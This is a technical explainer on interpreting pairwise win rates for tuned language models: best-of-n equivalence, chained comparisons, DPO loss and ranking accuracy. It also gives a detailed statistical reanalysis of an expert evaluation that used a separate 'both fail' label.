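We can also interpret a win rate by comparing it with how well the earlier version could do with several attempts. Suppose the earlier version writes n answers to a prompt, the judge picks the best, and that answer competes with one fresh answer from the same model. All n + 1 answers come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh answer therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected answer's win rate is n/(n + 1).

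| Answers to choose from | Win rate over one fresh answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

Conversely, a win rate of W is what the earlier version would achieve against a single one of its own answers by picking the best of W/(1 − W) answers. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 1.5 answers, a smaller gain than picking the better of two. InstructGPT's 73% against the SFT baseline corresponds to 2.7 answers, and its 85% against GPT-3 to 5.7. A tuned model can therefore reach 67% without writing anything the earlier version could not have written, if it writes on the first attempt what the earlier version would have produced as the better of two.

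The derivation assumes that the judge ranks all the answers to a prompt consistently, that the same ranking is used to pick the best answer and to decide the comparison, and that no answers tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when answers can tie and each tie counts as half a win. The win rate falls short of this limit by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability of the model's most likely answer. The gap is therefore tiny for long answers, which the model would hardly ever repeat, but it can be large for short ones. If the model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the best of four has a win rate of 72% instead of 80%, and the win rate cannot exceed 75% however many answers the model generates.

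An inconsistent judge also lowers the win rate of the best of n attempts, so InstructGPT's results, which came from human judges, probably correspond to more attempts than the formula gives.

One simple kind of tuning also has a maximum win rate of 67%. Suppose a developer draws pairs of answers from a model, has a judge choose between them, and trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers perfectly. Zhang and Ranganath show that the new model's win rate over the original is 50% plus twice the variance, within a prompt, of the answers' average chance of being preferred. If the judge ranks the answers consistently and without ties, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. If the judge finds all the answers about equally good, the variance is close to zero and the win rate stays close to 50%.

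On this scale, "best" means best according to the judge, which can differ from correct. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. For each model, a reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of N. As N grew, the scores of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell. If that reward model had been the judge, the win rate would have kept rising too.

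### How often, but not by how much

A win rate counts a slight improvement and a large one equally. Suppose that two tuned models each beat the earlier version on 60 of 100 prompts, and that the value of an answer is the time it saves the user:

| | On the 60 wins | On the 40 losses | Average per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | saves 1 minute | costs 1 minute | saves 12 seconds |
| Model B | saves 10 minutes | costs 30 minutes | costs 6 minutes |

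Two tuned models could each have a 60% win rate against the earlier version without both being an improvement. Model A is slightly better on most prompts. Model B is much better on most, but its losses include serious errors that the user has to find and undo, so users would be better off with the earlier version.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which answer won can always select the model that the developer would prefer, because the same wins and losses are compatible with different values for the answers. In their illustration, one model wins two prompts out of three through small improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins the third by avoiding a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100.

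The Bradley–Terry model converts how often an answer wins into a difference in reward, but that difference doesn't measure how much the improvement matters, because people may agree almost unanimously about something trivial. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with an obvious spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry gives the two corrections about the same value.

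A win rate counts each preferred answer as one win, regardless of how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer in a pair with the other. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and each judgment took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. In one pair, the worse answer was only an error code, and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both answers were accurate but one was more informative, and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

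A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The first model was likely to do better, since it had trained on the quantity it was predicting. The labelers also paid nothing, and the amounts people state can differ from what they would pay. Still, the experiment suggests that asking labelers about the size of an improvement is practical.

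A tuned model can also win most comparisons while the average value of its answers to users falls, because users can differ in how much a change matters to them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses a setup in which each user values every answer between 0 and 1. Users choose between answers according to Bradley–Terry, with a factor β that sets how strongly their choices depend on the difference in value. If β = 5, and the tuned model's answer is worth 0.2 more than the earlier version's to 80% of users and 1 less to the other 20%, the first group prefers it 73% of the time and the second almost never. The win rate is then 59%, but the average value falls by 0.04.

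Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every method of learning from the comparisons loses value in some cases. At β = 5, users in the worst-case population get about 40% of the best achievable average value, though typical losses may be much smaller.

### Chains of versions

A developer who tunes a model repeatedly often compares each version only with the one before it. Under Bradley–Terry, the developer can combine these results by multiplying the odds. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, so after two rounds with that win rate, the latest version has odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 of beating the first, or a 69% win rate. After three rounds the win rate over the first version is 77%, and after five it is 88%.

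Odds also multiply on the best-of-n scale. If version 2 always gives the better of two answers from version 1, and version 3 the better of two from version 2, then version 3 gives the best of four from version 1. Each version beats the previous one 67% of the time, or 2 to 1, and version 3 beats version 1 80% of the time, or 4 to 1.

The rule can fail when the improvements are uneven across prompts. Suppose each round of tuning makes the model certain to win on 20% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so each version has a 60% win rate over the one before. If the two rounds improve different prompts, version 3's win rate over version 1 is 70%, close to the prediction, but if they improve the same prompts, it is still 60%.

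The third version can even lose to the first:

| Share of prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | version 3 | version 2 | version 1 |
| 40% | version 2 | version 1 | version 3 |
| 40% | version 1 | version 3 | version 2 |

Version 2 beats version 1 on the top two rows, which hold 60% of the prompts. Version 3 beats version 2 on the top and bottom rows, also 60%. But version 3 beats version 1 only on the top row, so it wins on 20% of the prompts and loses on the rest. In the middle row, the second round of tuning worsened the answers more than the first had improved them. In the bottom row, it reversed only part of the decline from the first round. The judge ranks the three versions' answers consistently on every prompt, and the cycle appears only when the prompts are combined.

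This is an example of intransitive preferences, in which A beats B and B beats C but A loses to C. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such cycles either to inconsistent rankings on a single objective or to merging several objectives into one measure. Merging can happen within a single prompt if the judge weighs accuracy, brevity and tone together.

Measured win rates are usually less extreme than this. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The overall win rates contained no cycles, but they did not follow the chain rule exactly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% of the time against Claude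 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

On individual prompts, the judge's preferences were intransitive in 4% of cases for three models of clearly different strength and in 8.5% for three similar ones. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was intransitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of how close the models were in strength. Successive versions of a model are usually close in strength, so the chain rule deserves extra caution when applied to them. The chain rule also relies on Bradley–Terry scores, and Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models were more one-sided than such scores predicted.

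*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated tuning in which each new model supplies answers for the next round and may replace the reference model. It proves that if preferences are cyclic, large updates based mostly on the model's own answers can make the model oscillate instead of settling. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one might then see a series of wins while the model returned to where it began.

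Even without a cycle, later rounds do not always help. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks several tuning methods over three rounds against fixed opponents. One method's average win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52.4% after the second round to 50.8% after the third. A direct comparison with the first version requires one more evaluation but avoids relying on the chain rule.

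### DPO loss and ranking accuracy

Developers can follow DPO's training loss without generating any answers, so it is tempting to use it as a sign of progress. For each stored pair of answers,

loss = −log σ(β [log R₊ − log R₋])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). R₊ is the tuned model's probability of writing the preferred answer divided by the reference model's, and R₋ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. In DPO, β controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. Before training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69.

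The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. With β = 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.62. The lost probability goes to answers that are not in the data, which may be worse than either. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to such methods not fully accounting for unseen answers, but notes that DPO can improve a model's answers despite it.

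Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. First, the stored pairs do not reflect how often the tuned model would write each answer, which violates prevalence-consistency. Second, even if the developer constantly replaced these pairs with fresh answers, the loss would not be an average of any fixed increasing function of the judge's preferences.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show how badly longer training can turn out. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the starting model:

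| Passes through the data | DPO's win rate | Win rate of their alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became less likely again in each of the next three. The alternative loss strengthens the pull towards the starting model when a preferred answer loses probability. It prevented the decline, but the model trained with it barely improved on the starting model. The experiment used one model and one dataset, with settings chosen for DPO, so the size of the decline may differ in other cases.

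Ranking accuracy, another measure that uses stored pairs, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that well-known tuned models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initial ranking errors by the point of lowest validation loss.

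DPO rarely corrects such ranking errors because it rewards improvement relative to the reference model, which may be far from ranking the answers correctly. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 22% more likely per token over 100 tokens. The rejected answer is then about 430 million times as likely as the preferred one. With β = 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall from about 0.69 at the start of training to 0.13 before the order changes. Training can therefore make the preferred answer thousands of times more likely relative to the rejected one without correcting the ranking.

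A model can win many comparisons despite low ranking accuracy, because the judge sees the answers the model writes and not the probabilities it assigns to stored answers. In the Pythia experiment, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, so a developer who tracked only ranking accuracy and test loss would have missed the decline.

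Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. The developer should then report the chosen checkpoint's win rate on different prompts, because its win rate on the first set may be partly due to luck.

RLHF directly maximizes a form of win rate, but this does not guarantee a good result. In one experiment, Zhang and Ranganath trained a model against the same judge that later evaluated it. Its win rate over the starting model ranged from 42% to 55%, depending on the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Training with a learned reward model instead gave win rates of 55% to 70% on the same dataset. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the difficulty of the optimization mattered more than the accuracy of the training signal.

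## What did one evaluation with a separate label for joint failure find?

Sencar and colleagues compared three versions of a model in every pairing, let their judges mark a pair of answers as "both fail", and reported each judge's results separately. Their training data was meant to teach an Islamic framework, under which a good answer reasons from Islamic sources where they are relevant, separates consensus from legitimate disagreement, and points out questionable assumptions in the prompt.

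### Three models, all trained with DPO

All three models started from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, after further pretraining on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English text. The team put each one through SFT and then DPO, and varied only the data:

| Model | New example answers in SFT | New preference pairs in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No |
| SFT-Only | Yes | No |
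| SFT+DPO | Yes | Yes |

The name "SFT-Only" is misleading, because this model also went through DPO, on the same preference pairs as the Baseline. Comparing it with SFT+DPO tests the effect of adding 5,386 pairs to the DPO set, not whether DPO works. The added pairs made up 2.8% of the resulting set of about 195,000. The new SFT examples were a far smaller share of the SFT data, 2,782 out of roughly 2.9 million.

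There are two reasons to expect little from the new pairs. First, the team adapted its training pipeline from *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which documents a set of Arabic-centred models. That pipeline's DPO data already included pairs contrasting culturally aligned answers with misaligned ones, on topics such as religious traditions. If the team kept those pairs, the Baseline had already been preference-tuned towards a related goal. Second, the new pairs repeated much of the new SFT data. All their prompts came from it, and in 91% of pairs an expert had written the preferred answer. SFT-Only had therefore probably trained on most of the preferred answers already, so the pairs mainly added examples of what to avoid.

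### The prompts, the assessors and the four labels

Three teams of experts produced the training data, and each team's leader then wrote 50 of the 150 test prompts. The test prompts cover much the same topics as the training data, and six are close paraphrases of training prompts. Dropping those six would lower SFT-Only's win share against the Baseline by at most two points.

The same three leaders, here called assessors 1, 2 and 3 after their teams, then judged the answers to all 150 prompts in all three pairings, though assessor 2's results lack two judgments in one pairing. They saw the answers labeled only as A and B, in an order randomized for each prompt. They may still have recognized answers from the models with the new data, because those answers were on average more than twice as long as the Baseline's and the assessors had spent about a year supervising the writing of similar ones.

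The instructions listed six criteria, starting with factual correctness and consistency with the framework, and defined the labels as follows:

- **A is better** or **B is better**: one answer is clearly preferable overall.
- **Tie**: both answers are of comparably high quality. Assessors were not to use this label for two poor answers.
- **Both fail**: neither answer adequately addresses the request, or both contain significant errors.

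These definitions overlap. If both answers are inadequate but A is clearly less bad, "A is better" and "both fail" both apply. The instructions settled this only for critical errors, such as invented quotations or citations, where "both fail" was appropriate if both answers contained them. The definitions also leave out two equally mediocre answers that address the request, which are neither high-quality nor failures. Assessors had to decide such cases themselves and could easily disagree.

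### Results of the three comparisons

In this table, wins and losses are those of the model named first. The decisive win rate leaves out ties and joint failures.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Both fail | Decisive win rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Only against Baseline | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 78% | < .001 |
| SFT+DPO against Baseline | 45.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 78% | < .001 |
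| SFT+DPO against SFT-Only | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 57% | .166 |

The new SFT examples clearly helped. Each assessor preferred SFT-Only to the Baseline far more often than the reverse, by 53 judgments to 11, 87 to 21 and 91 to 33. But the size of the effect depended heavily on which team wrote the prompts. SFT-Only won 80.0% of judgments on Team 1's prompts, 33.3% on Team 2's and 40.7% on Team 3's. Without Team 1's prompts, it would have won 37% of judgments and lost 18%.

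SFT+DPO won less often against the Baseline than SFT-Only did, but it also lost less often, and the two decisive win rates are almost identical. SFT+DPO had more ties and more joint failures. When the assessors compared the two models directly, SFT+DPO led by 7 points. Its lower win share against the Baseline therefore does not by itself show that the new preference pairs made the model worse.

Only two of the three assessors gave SFT+DPO this lead over SFT-Only, although Sencar and colleagues describe the direction as consistent in every comparison. Assessor 1 gave SFT+DPO 15 wins and 16 losses, assessor 2 gave it 56 wins and 36 losses, and assessor 3 gave it 55 and 42.

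The three models scored about the same on standard benchmarks. On PalmX Islamic, a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, the Baseline scored 74.2% and the other two 74.0%. The new data seem to have changed how the models answered these questions more than what they knew about Islam.

### How the test arrives at p = .166

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the two models were equally good. Sencar and colleagues computed it in four steps:

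1. For each prompt, take the label that at least two of the three assessors chose.
2. Drop the prompts on which all three chose different labels. In the comparison of SFT+DPO with SFT-Only this removed 25.3% of the prompts, or 38, and left 112.
3. Drop the prompts on which the majority chose "tie" or "both fail".
4. Compute how often a fair coin would give the newer model at least as many of the remaining prompts. A split of 30 to 22, for example, gives .166.

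The majority vote avoids treating three verdicts on the same two answers as independent evidence, because doing so can make the result look more certain than it is. Whether the verdicts are combined or counted separately decides the test's outcome here. Counting all 220 decisive judgments separately, as 126 wins and 94 losses, gives a p-value of about .02.

But majority voting also discards information. A prompt with one win and two ties does not count, and a prompt with two wins and a loss counts as much as one with three wins. Discarding this information matters most when assessors rarely agree, as in this comparison, because each verdict then adds nearly as much information as a verdict on a new prompt. If wins and losses were as weakly correlated across assessors as the labels were overall, a test that kept every judgment and allowed for the correlation would give a p-value much nearer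 .02 than .166.

A p-value of .02 would still apply only to these three assessors. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people to simulate a comparison between a good model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was .019 when the test ignored that the same people had rated many items, and .045 when it took this into account. Three assessors are a much smaller group, and their net win rates for SFT+DPO over SFT-Only were −0.7, +13.3 and +8.7 points, so a fourth expert might well see no difference.

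Dropping prompts without a majority limits the result to prompts on which at least two experts agreed. It can also remove evidence that favors only one model. For example, if one expert prefers SFT+DPO, another calls a tie and the third says both fail, the prompt is dropped from the test even though nobody preferred SFT-Only.

The test is also one-sided, so it can detect an improvement but not harm. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about .33. The overall results against the Baseline would remain significant, but some results for individual prompt sets would not. On Team 2's prompts, for example, the p-value for SFT+DPO's advantage over the Baseline would rise from .029 to .058, above the usual threshold of .05.

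A test on so few decisive prompts would often fail to detect a real lead of 7 points, so the high p-value is not evidence that the new pairs had no effect.

### How much the assessors agreed

Sencar and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two assessors gave the same label to the same pair of answers. Pₑ is how often they would have done so by chance, given how common each label was. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all three comparisons it was .142. The two right-hand columns below follow from the kappas and the overall label rates:

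| Comparison | Kappa | Same label | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Only against Baseline | .183 | 46% | 34% |
| SFT+DPO against Baseline | .151 | 42% | 31% |
| SFT+DPO against SFT-Only | .036 | 30% | 28% |

An overall result can be reliable even when assessors often disagree on single prompts. All three assessors strongly preferred SFT-Only to the Baseline, though they often disagreed about which prompts it handled better. For SFT+DPO against SFT-Only, agreement was so close to chance that the labels are very weak evidence of which prompts the new pairs helped or hurt.

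Some of the disagreement comes from the "both fail" label, which assessor 1 used much more than the others:

| Comparison | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Only against Baseline | 32.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| SFT+DPO against Baseline | 31.3% | 14.2% | 10.7% |
| SFT+DPO against SFT-Only | 29.3% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

Assessor 1 gave 139 of the 215 joint-failure verdicts, or 65%. The 14.7% rate reported for the last comparison is the average of the three assessors' rates of 29%, 1% and 14%. With a different third assessor, it could have been half or double that.

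Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, call this kind of difference severity, meaning that some raters give lower scores than others whatever the quality of the answer. They reanalysed Stiennon and colleagues' ratings of news summaries. After they adjusted for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback rose to the top of the ranking, above the human-written summaries. Severity matters less when a judge only chooses between A and B, because it counts against both answers. "Both fail" depends on an absolute standard, so a severe judge uses it more. Every assessor judged every pairing, so assessor 1's severity did not favour any of the three models, but it raised all the joint-failure rates.

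Assessor 1 used "both fail" at nearly the same rate in all three comparisons, which looks more like a strict standard than carelessness. A strict assessor is not necessarily wrong, since experts can disagree because they hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts with a shared scoring guide. Agreement was poor, with intraclass correlations between .09 and .30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, and the team used interviews to trace this to different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged.

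The assessors might also have favoured the new data on prompts they had written themselves. Sencar and colleagues compared each assessor's verdicts on their own prompts with those on the rest. They found significant differences, but not in a consistent direction. This comparison is hard to interpret because the three sets of prompts differed so much. Adjusting for how often each assessor preferred SFT-Only overall and how well SFT-Only did on each set gives expected preference rates for SFT-Only over the Baseline of 64%, 40% and 50% for assessors 1, 2 and 3 on their own prompts. The actual rates were 64%, 44% and 62%, so only assessor 3 stands out.

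### Did the new preference pairs cause failures?

The joint-failure rate against the Baseline was 14.4% for SFT-Only and 18.8% for SFT+DPO. Either SFT-Only and SFT+DPO failed on mostly the same difficult prompts, or training on the new preference pairs made SFT+DPO fail on some prompts that SFT-Only got right. To find out, Sencar and colleagues took the prompts that each assessor had marked "both fail" for SFT+DPO and the Baseline, and checked how the same assessor had judged SFT-Only against the Baseline.

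For assessor 1, 80.9% of these prompts were joint failures in both comparisons, compared with only 4.8% for assessor 2 and 12.5% for assessor 3. SFT-Only had beaten the Baseline on 28.6% of assessor 2's prompts and 62.5% of assessor 3's. The researchers concluded that SFT-Only had largely handled these prompts adequately, and that DPO had made the responses to some of them worse.

The table below shows the overlap in numbers of prompts. The last column shows how many shared prompts to expect if an assessor's failure labels in the two comparisons were unrelated.

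| Assessor | Both fail, SFT-Only and Baseline | Both fail, SFT+DPO and Baseline | Shared prompts | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0.9 |

Only assessor 1's failure labels were repeatable, and they show no increase in failures. When SFT+DPO replaced SFT-Only, nine prompts became joint failures and ten stopped being joint failures.

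The evidence for regressions comes entirely from assessors 2 and 3, and much of it doesn't fit the explanation. The Baseline's answer was the same in both comparisons, so if an assessor considered it a failure and SFT-Only's answer adequate, SFT-Only should have won. But assessor 2 preferred SFT-Only on only 6 of the 21 prompts and gave 14 ties or wins to the Baseline. A tie meant that both answers were of high quality, so on those prompts assessor 2 had called the same Baseline answer both good and a failure. A Baseline win meant that SFT-Only's answer was worse than one the assessor considered a failure elsewhere, so it is little evidence that SFT-Only handled the prompt well.

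Assessor 3's verdicts fit a regression better, with SFT-Only winning on 10 of the 16 prompts. But assessor 3 preferred SFT-Only on 60.7% of all prompts, so 62.5% on these 16 is not unusual. At most 16 of the two assessors' 37 joint failures match the pattern a regression would produce.

A change in how the assessors applied the label could explain many of the rest. Assessor 2 used "both fail" 21 times when comparing SFT+DPO with the Baseline but only once when comparing it with SFT-Only. On the 50 prompts from Team 3, assessor 3 used it 5, 11 and 17 times in the three comparisons. People often change their minds about the same answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of whether both answers fall below a standard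 may be even less stable than choices between them.

Some regressions may still be real. For assessor 2, 20 prompts became joint failures with SFT+DPO, while at most 8 stopped being joint failures. For assessor 3, the numbers were 14 and 6. Random relabelling would tend to produce equal numbers in each direction, but a stricter threshold in one comparison would produce the same imbalance as a worse model. The direct comparison could help distinguish these two explanations, because SFT-Only should have beaten SFT+DPO on most of these prompts if SFT+DPO really got worse on them. The team plans to release the individual judgments, so other researchers can check this.

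The experts also described common faults in the inadequate answers. Some left out necessary context or treated historical practice as religious teaching. Others presented a contested position as settled, avoided the moral question, or gave a general question an Islamic framing it did not call for. Sencar and colleagues did not attribute any of these faults to a particular part of the training data.

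### Answer length

The new data made the answers much longer. Word counts over the 150 prompts were:

| Model | Mean | Median | Middle half of answers | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 152 | 151 | 98 to 199 | 391 |
| SFT-Only | 340 | 260 | 145 to 490 | 2,188 |
| SFT+DPO | 335 | 289 | 207 to 425 | 913 |

The means for the two newer models are about 2.2 times the Baseline's. The paper's text gives 2.7, which does not match its averages. Answers were more likely to win when they were much longer than the Baseline's. The correlation between the difference in length and winning was .355 for SFT-Only and .245 for SFT+DPO, so the difference in length statistically accounts for about 13% and 6% of the variation in which answer won.

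Sencar and colleagues reply that they partly intended the answers to be longer. The assessors' criteria included completeness, and under the framework answers should give context and describe scholarly disagreement, which is hard to do in 150 words. This defence is reasonable, because a short answer that ignores a major disagreement among scholars is worse by the standard the study tested. But a correlation cannot separate useful explanation from padding, and the researchers accept that some of the preference may be for length itself.

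Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SFT+DPO gave a longer answer than the Baseline on 89% of prompts and SFT-Only on 79%, yet SFT-Only had the higher win share. A more direct check would be to look at SFT-Only's record on the other 21% of prompts, where its answer was the same length as the Baseline's or shorter. It would be better still to add a second baseline trained to write longer answers without the new data.

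Length could explain some of SFT+DPO's 7-point lead over SFT-Only. The researchers rule this out because the two models' mean answer lengths are nearly equal, but a few very long answers raise SFT-Only's mean. One of them is 2,188 words, which is more than the roughly 2,000 tokens the models were built to handle and may be runaway text. SFT+DPO's median answer is 29 words longer, and it wrote fewer very short answers as well as fewer very long ones.

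## What can be concluded when both answers are poor?

Whether a judge reports a joint failure depends on the judge's standard as well as on the two answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe this with a threshold model. The judge perceives a quality q₁ in the tuned model's answer and q₀ in the earlier version's, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r:

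- If max(q₁, q₀) < r, the judge reports a joint failure.
- Otherwise the judge prefers the answer of higher quality.

Say that quality runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 6. Answers of quality 5 and 2 are a joint failure, although one is much better than the other. Answers of quality 7 and 2 give a win, and so do answers of quality 9 and 8. In this model a winner is always acceptable, but the losing answer may be anything from useless to nearly as good. (The model has no ties. A natural extension is to call a tie when both answers reach the threshold and are about equally good.)

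Even if neither model changes, both answers can be judged poor more often for three reasons. The threshold for an acceptable answer can rise, the judge can read more closely and notice more flaws, or harder prompts can make the answers worse.

### What three labels hide

Results recorded only as wins, losses and ties don't show whether either answer met the threshold. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used labels of this kind to test whether safety training damaged by later fine-tuning could be restored. The model under test and an uncensored base model answered harmful questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo picked the more harmful of the two answers or called them equally harmful. The harmlessness score was the net win rate.

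Two models tie every time and score zero whether both refuse every harmful request or both fully comply with every one.

Yi and colleagues told the judge to avoid calling answers equal wherever possible. This makes the score more sensitive to small differences, but when both answers are dangerous, the slightly less dangerous one will often get a win. Their safety-trained model scored +76 on one set of questions and +53 on another. The lower score may mean that it gave more harmful answers to the second set, or that the base model gave fewer, leaving less room to win. In principle, a model could score +76 while answering every question harmfully, if its answers were usually less harmful than the base model's. The score alone can't rule this out, but the paper's sample answers do, because they show the safety-trained model declining harmful requests.

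### Why both answers can fail

A "both fail" label fixes part of this problem, but a joint failure can have several causes, and the developer needs to respond to them differently.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The task is beyond both models | Neither version succeeds in many attempts, but an expert or a stronger model does |
| Tuning left an old defect in place | Both versions show the same fault, and both sometimes answer acceptably |
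| Tuning added a new defect | The tuned model repeatedly shows a fault that the earlier version's answers lack |
| The prompt is defective | Experts cannot write an answer that other experts accept |
| The judge is strict | Other judges accept one of the answers, or the judge rejects answers that experts have approved |

New defects are easy to miss when the earlier version also failed. Suppose the earlier version refuses a reasonable medical question, and the tuned model answers it with an invented dose. The judge marks both answers as failures, so the prompt counts as if nothing had changed, even though the invented dose is more dangerous than the refusal. To catch such cases, the judge has to record what was wrong with each answer.

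Repeated sampling helps to distinguish a model that can't answer a prompt well from one that can but usually doesn't, though it takes many attempts. If a model fails 20 times in a row on a prompt, its chance of success could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

The results that Sencar and colleagues published show how far one can get without further data. These are the joint-failure rates when their assessors compared SFT+DPO with the Baseline, split by the team that wrote the prompts:

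| | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 22% | 28% | 44% |
| Assessor 2 | 0% | 18% | 24% |
| Assessor 3 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

How often both answers are judged poor depends on the assessor and the prompts. Only assessor 1 found any joint failures on Team 1's prompts, so all 11 of them depend on one person's standard. But all three assessors found the most joint failures on Team 3's prompts and the fewest on Team 1's, and differences in strictness between assessors cannot explain that shared pattern.

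Team 3's prompts may be harder, or more of them may be defective. Unfamiliar topics are an unlikely explanation, because Team 3's test prompts were about as similar to the training prompts as the other teams' were. Having an expert answer each failed prompt would help to distinguish hard prompts from defective ones. If the other assessors accepted the expert's answer, the prompt would be sound and the failure would be due to the models. While building the training data, the experts left out a few examples because reviewers could not agree on the preferred answer. Checking test prompts for the same disagreement would catch many defective ones.

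Asking assessors why both answers were poor would also have taken little effort. They could leave a comment, for example that an answer was cut off or that the model had misunderstood the prompt, but the instructions reserved comments for exceptional cases. A one-line reason for every joint failure in this comparison would have required 84 notes across 448 judgments.

### How often did each model fail?

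Four labels also put limits on how often each model gives an unacceptable answer. Let W, L, T and J now stand for the shares of wins, losses, ties and joint failures, and make three assumptions:

1. Both answers in a joint failure are unacceptable.
2. Both answers in a tie are acceptable.
3. Every winning answer is acceptable.

The tuned model's answer is then unacceptable in every joint failure and acceptable in every win or tie. In the comparisons it lost, its answer may have been unacceptable or acceptable but worse, so its failure rate lies between J and J + L. By the same reasoning, the earlier version's failure rate lies between J and J + W.

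Sencar and colleagues do not report failure rates for single models, so the ranges below are a new calculation from their published shares for SFT+DPO against the Baseline:

| Model | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT+DPO | 18.8% | 18.8% + 12.7% = 31.5% |
| Baseline | 18.8% | 18.8% + 45.8% = 64.6% |

The two ranges overlap, so even with a decisive win rate of 78%, these labels do not show that the new data reduced failures. If every losing answer was acceptable, both models failed 18.8% of the time and the new data only improved answers that were already acceptable. If every losing Baseline answer was unacceptable and every losing SFT+DPO answer was acceptable, the failure rate fell by 45.8 points. In the opposite case, it rose by 12.7 points.

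Under the three assumptions, SFT+DPO gave an acceptable answer in at least 68.5% of judgments. We could not establish this minimum if assessors had been able to choose only win, loss or tie, because they would have had to record joint failures under one of those labels.

The third assumption is the weakest. It holds by definition in the threshold model, but the study's instructions also allowed the less bad of two inadequate answers to win. If 10% of SFT+DPO's wins were of this kind, the range for its failure rate would move up by 4.6 points, to between 23.4% and 36.1%. If any number of its wins could be of this kind, its failure rate could be as high as 77%, because only the ties would be certain to be acceptable.

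The ranges also differ by assessor:

| | SFT+DPO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 31% to 38% | 31% to 67% |
| Assessor 2 | 14% to 30% | 14% to 64% |
| Assessor 3 | 11% to 26% | 11% to 63% |

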